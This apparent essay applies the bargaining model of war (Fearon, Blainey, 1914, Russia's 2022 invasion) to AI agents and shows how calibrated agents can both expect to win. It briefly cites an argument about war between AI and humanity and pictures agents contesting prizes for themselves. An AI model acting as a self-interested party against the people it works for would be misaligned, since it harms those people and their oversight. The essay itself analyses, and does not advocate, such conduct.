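# Mutual Optimism and Overconfidence as Causes of War among AI Agents

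## What it means for both sides to expect to win

In the study of international relations, mutual optimism is the idea that wars start when both sides expect to do so well by fighting that no settlement satisfies both. The Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey gave the idea its best-known form in *The Causes of War* (1973), and political scientists later worked it into a model of bargaining. The model requires only two parties, a prize, a way of fighting over it that causes losses on both sides, and each side's estimate of how the fight would go, so it isn't limited to governments or humans. AI agents, programs that pursue goals and take actions with little supervision, can make such estimates too. Human leaders have often overrated their own strength and underrated their opponents', and it is an open question how far AI agents would do the same.

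Blainey studied some three centuries of wars and concluded that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength", a claim that Fearon (1995) criticizes in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. If two governments agree on which is stronger, the weaker one can see what it would lose by fighting and gives way, but if each thinks itself stronger, neither gives way. Blainey therefore called war "a dispute about measurements", a phrase quoted by Kirkus Reviews, and thought that peace returns once the two sides roughly agree on the measurements again. According to a Hoover Institution review, however, he objected to "miscalculation" as an explanation for war because the word only describes what it is supposed to explain, since at least one side has misjudged its position on the eve of every war. Loose versions of his own thesis are open to the same objection, because anyone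 can find the loser's optimism afterwards, so a usable theory has to state in advance how much optimism is too much.

### The bargaining model

Fearon, a political scientist, began by asking why two sides fight when war destroys lives and money. Both would do better to agree at the start on whatever division the war would end in, and keep what the fighting would destroy. Even if each side expected to gain more than it would lose, that does not explain why they fought, because a settlement could have given each side its expected gain without the loss.

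He illustrated the point with two parties who bargain over $100. Either can refuse to bargain and fight instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $50 minus $20, or $30, to each. Many splits give both parties more than $30, and both would do better with any of these than by fighting. According to Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, the resulting view of war as a failure of bargaining replaced the older picture of states pursuing victory.

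The general version needs only a little algebra. Let the prize be worth 1, and let the winner of a war take all of it. Side 1 believes that it would win with probability p1, and fighting would cost it c1, measured as a fraction of the prize. Its expected value of fighting is

p1 × 1 + (1 − p1) × 0 − c1 = p1 − c1.

Side 1 will refuse any settlement that gives it less than this. Side 2 reasons in the same way from its own estimate p2 and its own cost c2, and will refuse anything below p2 − c2. A settlement has to meet both demands out of a prize of 1. It cannot do so when

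(p1 − c1) + (p2 − c2) > 1.

The bargaining range, the set of divisions that both sides prefer to fighting, is empty when p1 + p2 − 1 > c1 + c2. This means that the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1, and the excess is greater than the total cost of the war.

Suppose, here and in all later examples, that the prize is worth 1 and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.15. If both sides put their chances of winning at 0.60, each values war at 0.45 and will accept no less in a settlement. Their demands add up to 0.90, so any split that gives side 1 between 0.45 and 0.55 leaves both better off than fighting. If both put their chances at 0.70, each demands at least 0.55, and no split can satisfy both because the demands add up to 1.10. The threshold is 0.65 each, where only an even split is acceptable to both sides and they are indifferent between it and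 war.

| Estimates of winning (side 1, side 2) | Sum of the estimates | Value of fighting (side 1, side 2) | Side 1's share in an acceptable deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 0.60, 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 0.70, 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.55, 0.55 | none |
| 0.80, 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.65, 0.05 | 0.65 to 0.95 |
| 0.90, 0.50 | 1.40 | 0.75, 0.35 | none |

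In a war without draws, the two sides' true chances of winning add up to 1. The true values of fighting for the two sides therefore add up to 1 minus the combined costs, here 0.70, which always leaves a range of deals 0.30 wide that both sides should prefer to war. Those deals still exist when both sides are too optimistic, but the optimism keeps them from recognizing that the deals are better than fighting.

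Fearon's result rests on three assumptions: that there is one true probability of victory, even if nobody knows it; that the sides do not enjoy gambling for its own sake; and that they can divide the prize finely. The third looks the weakest, since two princes cannot share a throne, but Fearon argued that states can usually make up the difference with money or with concessions on other issues. He noted that the United States bought Alaska from Russia, and that Mafia families have used lotteries to allot construction contracts they might otherwise have fought over. He suspected that when states treat an issue as indivisible, the reason is usually domestic politics rather than the issue itself.

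### Joint overestimates, mutual optimism and one-sided optimism

If two sides each put their chance of winning at 0.60, they cannot both be right, because their estimates add up to 1.20. This joint overestimate still leaves room for a deal that both sides prefer to war, because the excess of 0.20 is smaller than the combined cost of 0.30. Mutual optimism in the strict sense requires the excess to be larger than the cost, as it is when both estimates are 0.70. To show that optimism caused a war, it is therefore not enough to show that both sides overestimated their chances; one also has to know what they expected the war to cost them.

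In one-sided optimism, only one side rates its chances above what the evidence supports. Often this does not prevent peace. In the fourth row of the table, side 1 claims a 0.80 chance of winning and side 2 claims only 0.20, so if the true odds are even, side 2 settles peacefully but on worse terms than its true odds justify. But if the opponent keeps to a realistic estimate, a large enough error by the optimistic side can eliminate the whole bargaining range, as in the last row.

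The war of 1904 between Russia and Japan came close to this pattern. Fearon recounts that Russian leaders thought victory almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance, and only if it attacked at once. The estimates summed to well over 1, although Japan's was modest. Russia refused serious concessions over Korea and Manchuria because its leaders did not believe that Japan would dare to attack. The excess in the sum empties the bargaining range in the same way whether it comes from one side's overconfidence or both sides', but a remedy for overconfidence would have had little to correct in Japan.

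Slantchev's lecture notes, *National Security Strategy* (2014), split the disagreement between two sides into two factors. Side 1 may be strong or weak, and neither side is sure which. The sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1, and the excess equals the difference between the probabilities they give to "side 1 is strong", multiplied by how much strength changes side 1's chance of winning. Suppose side 1 wins 90% of the time if strong and 10% if weak. If side 1 thinks itself strong with probability 0.75 and side 2 puts that probability at 0.25, each side gives itself a 70% chance of winning, and the excess is 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40, more than the cost of 0.30. If strength matters less, so that side 1 wins 65% of the time if strong and 35% if weak, even complete disagreement, with side 1 certain that it is strong and side 2 certain that it is weak, produces an excess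 of only 0.30. That equals the cost, so the range never quite becomes empty. Slantchev gives an untested technology that might prove decisive in battle as an example of something that widens the gap between side 1's chances if strong and if weak.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Fearon listed three sources of conflicting estimates. First, emotion can bias leaders, for instance when they come to believe their own rhetoric about their soldiers' courage. Blainey relied on this explanation and wrote of moods with no basis in fact. Second, the world is complicated enough for capable analysts to reach different conclusions from the same facts. Third, a side may have private information, meaning knowledge of its own strength or motives that the other side lacks. In 1950, as Slantchev recounts, China moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea by night, and the American planners who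 judged a Chinese intervention unlikely did not know the soldiers were there.

Fearon borrowed a strict definition of rational disagreement from the game theorist John Harsanyi, who held that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same beliefs. Under this definition, rational agents can disagree only because they have private information. Harsanyi's claim assumes that the agents have a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information. Two card players have a common prior if they agree on the odds of every hand before the deal and differ afterwards only because each has seen different cards.

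A fact is common knowledge when both sides know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. If a referee announces the score aloud to both captains, it becomes common knowledge. If she whispers it to each of them in private, both know the score, but neither can be sure that the other does. Game theorists disagree about whether rational sides can go to war because of optimism. Slantchev and Tarar argue that they can in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011).

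Sharing private information could in principle resolve any trouble it causes, but in Fearon's account each side has reasons to bluff. A weak side gets better terms if its opponent believes it is strong, so the opponent discounts whatever it is told. A strong side may also stay silent. If the Chinese had revealed their troops in 1950, for example, American aircraft could have bombed them.

Sides can also misjudge each other's resolve, which is how much a side values the prize relative to the cost of fighting. A state that would endure a long war for a border province has more resolve over it than one that would give it up after the first casualties. Resolve is part of the model's cost term, c, which is smaller for a side that cares more about the prize. Fearon used this to correct Blainey, pointing out that war can break out between sides that agree completely about their relative strength.

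Changing the numbers above shows how. Suppose both sides agree that the odds are even, and side 1 makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand. Side 1 thinks there is an 80% chance that side 2's cost of war is 0.15, in which case side 2 will accept any demand up to 0.65 of the prize. There is a 20% chance that side 2 is more resolved, with a cost of only 0.05, and will fight over anything above 0.55. Demanding 0.55 guarantees side 1 that amount, while demanding 0.65 gives it an 80% chance of 0.65 and a 20% chance of a war worth 0.35, for an average of 0.59. Side 1 therefore does better to demand 0.65 and risk war, even though a bargaining range exists whichever opponent it faces. Side 1 is optimistic about side 2's willingness to yield, but this is not mutual optimism, because both sides agree on the odds of winning.

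### Overconfidence and calibration

Psychologists have used the word "overconfidence" for at least three things, which Moore and Healy distinguish in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008). Overestimation means rating one's own performance too highly, as when a student believes she answered five of ten quiz questions correctly but only answered three correctly. Overplacement means rating oneself too highly relative to others, as when she thinks her score was the best in the class although half the class did better. Overprecision means being too certain that one's beliefs are accurate. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains a quantity such as the length of the Nile, the ranges contain the true value less than half the time.

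A theory of war has to distinguish between these kinds of overconfidence, because one can increase while the other decreases. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks people overestimate their scores but believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they underestimate their scores but believe they did better. They attribute this to people knowing their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well. Both guesses therefore fall between the true score and what people had expected beforehand, and the guess about others stays closer to the expectation. Suppose everyone expected to score 5 on a quiz and everyone scored 1. A typical student might guess 2 for herself and 4 for the rest, overestimating her own score while wrongly believing that she did worse than the others. In one study they cite, students gave themselves on average a 6% chance of beating a fellow student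 in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon. If two rivals thought this way, their estimated chances of winning would add up to only 12%, and neither would want the contest.

A chance of winning depends on the two sides' relative strength, so overestimating one's own forces does not by itself produce a joint overestimate. A general who overestimates his own army by a fifth and the enemy's by a third will underestimate his chance of winning. Overplacement directly raises p1 and p2. Overprecision affects them less directly, by pushing an estimate further from even odds than the evidence justifies. If the evidence supports 60% and an analyst reports 90%, she will alarm or embolden her government, depending on which side she thinks will win. Moore and Healy found overprecision more persistent than overestimation or overplacement.

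The usual test of stated probabilities is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Judging this takes a record of many forecasts, so one lost war does not show that a leader who gave himself a 70% chance of winning was badly calibrated.

### What "war" means between AI agents

For AI agents, "war" here means any costly contest, military or not, that two parties choose even though a settlement was available given the true odds. Fearon pointed to a close parallel in law, where economists had first attributed expensive trials to litigants' differing expectations about the verdict and later to each litigant's private information about the strength of its case. Two agents negotiating a patent dispute for rival companies are at war in this sense if each advises against settling because it gives its own side a 70% chance of winning.

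AI agents may differ in what they have at stake. An agent that advises a state estimates the chance of winning, but people make the decision and bear the losses, and they can discount the advice. An agent that acts for a firm may both estimate and decide, with the firm's money at risk. An agent that acts for itself would keep what it won and bear the losses. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), Goldstein applies the bargaining model to a conflict of this last kind, between AI and humanity. He argues that failures of information would be especially likely there, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure and AI systems are hard to interpret. He does not discuss conflicts between two AI agents, but a rival agent would presumably have some of the same trouble judging its opponent.

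The cost of fighting may differ more between wars and contests among programs than optimism does. If each side expects a war to cost it more than half the value of the prize, both can be certain of victory and still find a division they prefer to fighting. A contest between programs over computing resources or market share might cost each side only 0.02 of what is at stake. In that case, if each side put its chance of winning at 0.53, no division would be acceptable to both.

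## The outbreaks of war in 1914 and 2022

The bargaining model depends on what each side believes before the fighting starts, and historians have unusually full records of these beliefs for the war of 1914. On 28 June, an assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne in Sarajevo. The Austrian government blamed Serbia, sent it an ultimatum and began shelling Belgrade on 29 July. Within a week, Germany, Russia, France and Britain had joined the war. Herwig (2011), in *Military Doomsday Machine*, finds that no more than about a dozen people in each capital made the decision to go to war. A side's estimate of its chances in 1914 therefore means what these few people believed, and they often disagreed among themselves.

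### What leaders expected in 1914

German leaders faced a war against France in the west and Russia in the east. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the General Staff until 1906, left his successor a plan to march around the French fortresses through Belgium and the Netherlands, destroy the French army about forty days after mobilization, and then send the troops east. Van Evera's *Causes of War* collects signs that German leaders were confident a plan like this would work. Major-General Georg von Waldersee thought in May 1914 that the chances of a speedy victory were very favourable. On 31 July the Bavarian ambassador in Berlin reported that the General Staff counted on conquering France in four weeks, and in early August the Kaiser told departing troops that they would be home before the leaves fell.

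Schlieffen's successor, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, was much less hopeful. *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, Oliver Stein's article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, reports that Moltke came to expect a long war whether or not the plan succeeded. He dropped the invasion of the Netherlands so that a blockaded Germany could keep importing goods through Dutch territory, which would have been of little use in a war of forty days. He also tried to build up long-term stocks, but the War Ministry blocked him because its officials thought modern economies were so fragile that whoever lost the first battles would give up. His greatest worry was the growth of the Russian army. The General Staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest Germany would have hardly any prospect of beating it, and in December 1912 Moltke had said of the coming war, "the sooner, the better".

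Ryan Easterday, a US naval officer, writes in The Strategy Bridge's *The Fallacy of the Short, Sharp War* that Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg expected three to four months of fighting. By Easterday's account, the military planners saw their plan as the best of several bad options, but the chancellor took its timetable as a forecast and nobody questioned him. If that is right, the optimism arose because knowledge was split between them. The planners knew how much had to go well and the chancellor knew what would follow if it did, but he never had to weigh that outcome by its likelihood. He was also inconsistent, speaking of both a "brief storm" and a "leap into the dark".

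German officials also hoped the war would stay small. On 18 July the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, argued that Russia was not ready to strike, and that the more boldly Austria acted and the more firmly Germany supported it, the more likely Russia was to keep quiet. His prediction, which was partly a judgment of Russian resolve, was wrong.

In Vienna, the chief of the general staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, had asked for war year after year, and the government had refused each time. In Herwig's account, the government changed its position in 1914 because it feared that Austria-Hungary would decline irreversibly, as the Ottoman Empire had, if it let the murder pass. *Imagined War* (2025), David Morgan-Owen's survey of pre-war expectations for 1914-1918-online, adds that Austrian and Serbian leaders could both picture a local war between their two countries, as German policymakers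 did for much of July. Any estimate they made of their chances was therefore partly an estimate for a local war rather than the wider war that followed.

Some Russian officers boasted of reaching Berlin in six weeks, and others spoke of victory within two or three months. The planners were less optimistic. They hoped for a quick success against Austria-Hungary, but some doubted that so few railways could support an advance into East Prussia, and they tended to think both Russia and Germany could sustain a long war. Russia's political leaders feared that the country would lose its standing as a great power if it abandoned Serbia.

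French staff officers expected a victory that would let the allies redraw the map of Europe. But according to 1914-1918-online, their commander, Joseph Joffre, meant his opening attacks to pin down German troops while the Russians advanced in the east, and hoped that a series of limited blows, rather than a single battle, would bring the Germans to negotiate. Some French and Russian planners also overrated what the British navy could do, and thought that cutting off Germany's overseas trade might end the war within four months.

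The British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the House of Commons in August 1914 that Britain would suffer little more by fighting than by standing aside. The government's actions at the time fit badly with this claim. With hardly any political debate, it began raising a mass army that could not be ready until well into 1915. The Admiralty requisitioned millions of tons of merchant shipping and ordered warships that would enter service in mid-1915 at the earliest. Ministers who expected peace by Christmas would have had no reason to pay for any of this, so their orders are better evidence of what they expected than Grey's speech, which he gave while preparing Parliament for war. British leaders seem to have expected a long war and to have thought its length would favour them.

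### The short-war illusion and its critics

The historian Lancelot Farrar drew on his research on Germany to popularize the idea of a "short-war illusion", and by the 1980s the consensus was that the leaders of 1914 had expected a short war. Van Evera still reads the evidence this way, in line with Blainey's thesis. He thinks the leaders made two separate errors, one about who would win and one about the losses that winning would involve.

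Overestimating the chance of winning and underestimating the cost of war each make the other more dangerous. Two sides that each put their chance of winning at 0.60 can still settle if each expects war to cost 0.15, because each would then accept 0.45. If both wrongly expect a cost of only 0.05, each demands at least 0.55. The demands add up to 1.10, which is more than there is to divide, so the joint overestimate has become mutual optimism. On the short-war reading, 1914 is therefore close to a model case for the theory.

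Many historians now reject that reading. Stig Förster disputed it in a 1995 article on the German General Staff. According to 1914-1918-online, he argues that German military leaders knew a long war was possible and risked it anyway, partly because their high social standing depended on their claim that they could deliver victories. Mulligan (2019), in *Armageddon*, finds that politicians and diplomats understood that a general war would bring revolution, chaos and impoverishment. Morgan-Owen concludes that no side had a consensus that the war would be short, and he explains the plans for rapid offensives as attempts to escape the long war that the planners feared. He also notes that people in Britain used the phrase about the war "being over by Christmas" to criticize men who had not yet enlisted.

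The two schools are closer than they seem. Herwig describes, in the same paragraph, both a short-war illusion among most general staff planners and their fear of a prolonged war. A planner could hold both attitudes if he prepared only for a short war because he did not know how to handle a long one.

If leaders did expect a ruinous war, mutual optimism becomes harder to defend as the explanation. With costs that high, only a very large joint overestimate could have ruled out a deal. They may still have had one, because how long a war will last and who will win it are different questions. German leaders could hope that a quick blow would succeed while British, French and Russian leaders hoped to outlast it. But the documents contain hardly any probabilities, and nobody can add up estimates that the leaders never made. The evidence is fairly good that both sides thought they could win, and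 much weaker that they thought it would be cheap. (Debs, a political scientist, has modelled the July Crisis on the assumption that the governments were rational.)

The critics' evidence also fits an explanation that does not depend on optimism. Suppose German and Russian leaders agreed that Germany had an even chance of winning a war in 1914 and would have a 30% chance in 1917. With costs of 0.15, war was worth 0.35 to Germany in 1914 and would be worth 0.15 in 1917. Once Russia was stronger, it could negotiate a settlement that left Germany with only 0.15. Leaving aside what Germany would enjoy in the meantime, its leaders did better to fight at once unless Russian leaders could bind themselves not to use their later strength. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Moltke's remark of 1912 fits this explanation well, as does Herwig's finding that fear dominated the discussions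 in every capital.

Correcting mistaken estimates would have made war less likely in some cases but not in others. Bethmann Hollweg might have hesitated if he had learned how little Moltke trusted the timetable. But German leaders with perfect information about Russian rearmament might have been keener to fight.

### Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022

Dominic Johnson, a political scientist who has written a book on overconfidence and war, sees Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 as another case of overconfidence. In *The War Puzzle Revisited* (2023), a commentary for RSIS, a Singapore research school, he writes that Russia and many outside observers expected a quick victory. His evidence includes the early attempt to seize Kyiv and the strategy, logistics and manpower behind it. He adds that Russian leaders underestimated Ukraine's ability and will to resist, the breadth of the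 sanctions and the help Ukraine would get from its allies. *Inside Vladimir Putin's Hall of Mirrors* also traces the decision partly to a misjudgment of Western resolve, but cautions that reliable data were scarce when it was written. Outsiders still have to infer much of what the Kremlin believed in 2022 from what it did, whereas historians of July 1914 have nearly all the documents they need except Serbia's.

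İdrisoğlu and Spaniel (2024), in *Information problems and Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, attribute the error to an unusual kind of private information, in which Russian leaders did not know the condition of their own army. They argue that chronic problems between Russia's civilian leaders and its military left the army unprepared for the war and the Kremlin unaware of this. The Ukrainian government had reports of these problems and also knew how determined it was to resist. Russia therefore demanded more on the eve of the war than Ukraine would accept.

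It is unclear whether this was an error of reasoning. Putin may have reasoned correctly from the reports he received, and many outside observers also expected a quick victory, which suggests that the public evidence pointed that way. But a careful leader who knows that subordinates hide bad news would discount their good news. Some scholars describe the misjudgment as hubris and self-deception.

Ukrainian leaders publicly played down the danger in the months before the invasion and resisted large-scale mobilization. From the autumn of 2021, American and British intelligence services warned of an invasion, but European services and most analysts thought Putin only wanted to force Ukraine to give up Crimea and the Donbas without a large war, according to Rosa and Benati (2025) in *The Alliance Dilemma and the Onset of War*. Tuncdogan (2025), in *Why Many Underestimated Russia's Invasion Risk*,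 recalls that major media outlets still called an invasion unlikely hours before the first strikes.

Western observers who expected no invasion misjudged what Putin wanted, while those who expected Kyiv to fall misjudged the two armies. Only the second mistake was about the chance of winning, and it overrated Russia's chances. A false belief that no attack is coming can still contribute to a war, because it makes refusing a demand look safer than it is. Rosa and Benati build a formal model that links three failures: misunderstanding of Russia's war aims, weak deterrence by the United States and NATO, and an unclear message to Ukraine that may have emboldened it. They treat both sides' choices as necessary for the war but do not claim that both sides overrated their armies.

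In the model, war can break out even if Ukraine has little optimism. Suppose Russian leaders put their chance of winning at 0.90 and their cost of fighting at 0.15 of the value of the prize, while the Ukrainian government gave itself only a 0.35 chance but cared so much about the outcome that its cost was only 0.05. Russia then demands at least 0.75 of the prize and Ukraine at least 0.30, so no settlement can satisfy both. If Russian leaders had agreed with the Ukrainians that Russia's chance was 0.65, they would have settled for 0.50, leaving a range of possible deals 0.20 wide. These numbers are invented, but the evidence also shows optimism mainly on one side, as it does for Russia and Japan in 1904.

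Some authors describe the optimism in the Ukraine war as mutual. The Brussels School of Governance's *Bargaining with Blood* holds that each side believed it had a reasonable chance of victory, but it describes the war after several weeks of fighting, when Ukrainian leaders had seen the Russian army perform. Optimism at that stage can explain why the war continued, but it is little evidence of why the war began. The Toda Peace Institute's *Contested Future Paths in the War Against Ukraine* finds false assumptions in Russia, Ukraine and NATO. That is probably true, but a false assumption is not necessarily optimism about winning.

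Smith (2024), in *Commitment problems and Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, argues that a commitment problem created by an expected shift in power helps to explain both governments' decisions, since a side that expects to weaken would rather fight now than negotiate from a worse position later. This explanation is compatible with overconfidence, because a leader who fears that their country will weaken may also expect an easy victory now.

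### Van Evera's claim and the missing crises

Van Evera makes a much broader claim: "At least some false optimism about relative power preceded every major war since 1740". He surveyed thirty wars, from the Peloponnesian War to the Gulf War of 1991, and Johnson repeats the claim in his commentary on Ukraine. The outbreaks of war in 1914 and 2022 are both consistent with it. This is unsurprising, because one overconfident general on one side would count as "at least some" false optimism, whatever the people who decided to go to war believed.

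Van Evera's category of optimism is broad enough to include Japan's attack on the United States in 1941, although he grants that Japanese leaders saw only some chance of victory and were not confident of it. According to The Strategy Bridge, Admiral Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, thought the chances slim and opposed the war. Prime Minister Tojo compared the decision to closing one's eyes and jumping. This looks more like desperation than optimism. Van Evera's list also includes the confidence of countries under attack. In 1940 the Dutch expected to hold their main defensive line for three months, but it fell in three days. It is hard to see how a more accurate Dutch estimate would have stopped Hitler from invading.

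Even if serious false optimism did precede every war on the list, it wouldn't follow that optimism causes war. Imagine 100 crises, of which 30 ended in war, with optimism present before all 30. The list of wars would be the same however common optimism was in the 70 crises that ended peacefully. If optimism was present in all 70, it made no difference to the risk of war. If it was present in only 10 of them, then 30 of the 40 optimistic crises led to war and none of the other 60 did, which would be a striking result.

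Van Evera discusses the rule that a theory of war should also be tested against cases of peace. He writes of this and similar rules, "I have never found these rules useful", and says that his case studies break them all. He also admits that he did not systematically measure optimism in peacetime, but his impression is that it is much rarer then. He gives examples of undue pessimism, such as the British naval panics of the nineteenth century and the American fear of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. These examples are useful, but most come from arms races rather than from crises in which a government had to choose between fighting and giving way. Britain's surrender to German demands in 1938 suits his purpose better, because British officials gave way partly from an exaggerated fear of German air power.

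Van Evera's evidence also mixes what leaders thought with what they wanted others to think. The Kaiser was encouraging soldiers on their way to the front. In July 1990 Saddam Hussein told the American ambassador that her society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle. Van Evera lists this as overconfidence, but a ruler about to invade Kuwait had good reason to say it to an American whether or not he believed it. The peacetime examples have the reverse problem, since officials who want a larger military budget gain by making the enemy look strong. Private letters and preparations that required sacrifices, such as Moltke's care for Dutch neutrality, are less open to this doubt.

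Hindsight distorts the record further, because historians who know which side lost look for signs of its overconfidence. Before the war of 1870, the French army gave its officers maps of Prussia but none of France. If France had won, historians would treat the same fact as evidence of good preparation.

The years before 1914 contain some of the missing cases. In 1905 Schlieffen, the head of the German General Staff, was convinced that Germany could defeat France within a few weeks. The Russian army was weak after defeat by Japan and revolution at home, and he asked for a preventive war. The government refused, and 1914-1918-online suggests that the request probably cost him his post. In 1914 his successor expected a long war and feared the growth of the Russian army, and Germany fought. The head of the General Staff was therefore more confident in 1905 than in 1914, the opposite of what the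 short-war thesis predicts. Two crises are weak evidence, especially since civilians made the decision both times. Statistical tests that include peaceful crises can make the same comparison on a larger scale.

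## Two calibrated agents that both expect to win

The records of 1914 and 2022 do not establish whether leaders reasoned badly or reasoned well from poor information. A constructed example can at least show whether two sides can both expect to win without either making a mistake.

Two AI agents contest a prize worth 1, and fighting costs each of them 0.15. Each agent is strong or weak with probability 1/2, independently of the other, and knows only its own type. Agents of the same type have even chances against each other, and a strong agent beats a weak one 90% of the time. Both agents know all of this. A strong agent's opponent is as likely to be strong as weak, so its chance of winning is

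1/2 × 0.50 + 1/2 × 0.90 = 0.70.

For a weak agent, the same calculation gives 1/2 × 0.10 + 1/2 × 0.50 = 0.30. Each of the four pairings below occurs in a quarter of all contests.

| Types (agent 1, agent 2) | Forecasts of own victory | Sum | True chances | Agent 1's share in a deal, on private forecasts | Agent 1's share in a deal, if both know both types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong, strong | 0.70, 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.50, 0.50 | none | 0.35 to 0.65 |
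| strong, weak | 0.70, 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| weak, strong | 0.30, 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.15 to 0.45 | 0.00 to 0.25 |
| weak, weak | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.15 to 0.85 | 0.35 to 0.65 |

When both agents are strong, each demands at least 0.55 and no deal is possible. This is mutual optimism in the strict sense, although neither agent has reasoned badly. Across the four pairings the forecasts sum to 1.00 on average, because two weak agents underrate their chances by as much as two strong agents overrate theirs. The effects on peace don't cancel out, because optimism eliminates the range of possible deals between two strong agents, while pessimism only widens the range for two weak agents, who would have found a deal anyway.

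### Calibration against a confident opponent

Suppose the agents fight 400 practice contests, 100 of each pairing. Agent 1 is strong in 200 of them and wins 50 against strong opponents and 90 against weak ones, for a total of 140, or 70%. It is weak in the other 200 and wins 60, or 30%. Both rates match its forecasts, so a developer who checked this record would find that the agent was perfectly calibrated.

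If the developer also sorts the contests by the opponent's forecast, agent 1's forecasts no longer match its win rates. In the 100 contests where both agents forecast 0.70, agent 1 won 50. In the 100 where it forecast 0.70 and its opponent forecast 0.30, it won 90. Its forecast was 0.20 too high in the first group and 0.20 too low in the second, and these errors cancel when the two groups are combined.

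This matters because agents in real use would not fight all 400 contests. If they settled whenever their private forecasts left room for a deal, they would fight only when both were strong. Both would have forecast 0.70 before every one of these fights, and each would win half of them. A historian who studied only the wars, as Van Evera did, would find a joint overestimate before every war and might conclude that the agents were overconfident. (An agent could also lower its forecast on seeing that its opponent is willing to fight, and game theorists dispute how much difference that makes.)

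The cross-calibration test proposed in *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) would detect the discrepancy. Unlike the ordinary calibration test, it checks outcomes separately for every combination of forecasts that recurs. If one economist repeatedly gives a 40% chance of rising unemployment in the same months in which another gives 30%, the frequency in those months cannot match both forecasts, so at least one economist fails. In the contest between two strong agents, agent 1 gives itself a 0.70 chance of winning and agent 2 gives agent 1 a 0.30 chance. The true chance is 0.50, so both fail. They also fail when a strong agent 1 meets a weak agent 2, although they agree that agent 1 has a 0.70 chance, because the true chance is 0.90.

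An agent can reason well and still fail this test. In Feinberg and Stewart's setting, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities always passes, but neither agent here could know them, because each made its forecast before hearing the other's. A fair test would therefore require each agent to be calibrated on average before they compare forecasts, and calibrated given the opponent's forecast only afterwards.

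Passing the ordinary test does not show much either. An agent that ignored its own type and always forecast 0.50 would be perfectly calibrated over the 400 contests, since it wins half of them. Feinberg and Stewart cite Foster and Vohra's earlier proof that a forecaster with no knowledge can pass the ordinary test, whatever happens, by choosing its forecasts partly at random. Two agents that always forecast 0.50 would never fight, because each would settle for 0.35. Mutual optimism appears in the example only because the agents use what they know about their own types.

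### Comparing forecasts

Suppose the two strong agents talk honestly. Agent 1 announces that it has a 0.70 chance of winning. A weak agent would have announced 0.30, so agent 2 infers that agent 1 is strong and lowers its estimate of its own chance from 0.70 to 0.50. Agent 2 then announces that agent 1's chance is 0.50. A weak agent 2 would have announced 0.90, so agent 1 infers that agent 2 is strong. After these two messages, both agents estimate their chance of winning at 0.50, and both would accept any split that gives agent 1 between 0.35 and 0.65.

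Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two agents with a common prior must give an event the same probability if their probabilities for it are common knowledge. Imagine an outsider who shares the agents' prior and knows only what is common knowledge between them. If it is common knowledge that agent 1 gives the event 0.70, the outsider does not know what evidence agent 1 has, but knows that agent 1 would give 0.70 on any evidence it might have. The outsider's own probability is an average over those possibilities, so it must also be 0.70. If it were also common knowledge that agent 2 gives 0.30, the same argument would make the outsider's probability 0.30. The outsider has only one probability for the event, so the two agents' probabilities must be equal.

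Two agents can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Aumann gave an abstract example that can be restated with cards. A dealer draws A, B, C or D with equal probability, and the agents estimate the chance that the card is A or D. Agent 1 learns whether the card is in the pair A and B or in the pair C and D, while agent 2 learns only whether it is D. If the card is A, agent 1 estimates 1/2 and agent 2 estimates 1/3, and each can work out the other's estimate. They can still disagree because agent 2 cannot rule out C, and if the card were C, agent 1 would not know whether agent 2's estimate was 1/3 or 1.

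Even though both agents already know the numbers, announcing them resolves the disagreement. When agent 2 announces 1/3, it becomes public that the card is not D. If the card were C, agent 1 would now know that it was neither A nor D, and would change its number. Agent 1 instead repeats 1/2, so agent 2 rules out C and moves to 1/2.

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) showed that this back-and-forth always ends in agreement if the agents share a prior and each has only finitely many possible pieces of evidence. It also gives cases in which both agents repeat the same conflicting forecasts for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree. An auditor who reads a log of two agents repeating incompatible forecasts therefore can't conclude that either is being stubborn. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) claims that any finite conversation,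 however crazy it sounds, is rational in some context, so the auditor would need to know what each agent knew in order to judge them.

Agents can agree and still be inaccurate. Lehrer and Samet (2011), in *Agreeing to agree*, describe two firms, each either profitable or losing money and each knowing only its own results. If all four combinations are equally likely, each firm always assigns a probability of 1/2 to both being profitable or both losing money. They agree, and their agreement is common knowledge, but they would know the answer if they showed each other their accounts. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found such cases rare, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a condition under which agents that agree are also accurate. Roughly, the agents' pieces of information must partly substitute for one another, whereas the firms' accounts are useful only in combination. Agents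 don't need accurate estimates to avoid war, however. Once they share any estimate of agent 1's chance of winning, the chances they give themselves add up to 1 and a deal exists.

### How long agreement takes

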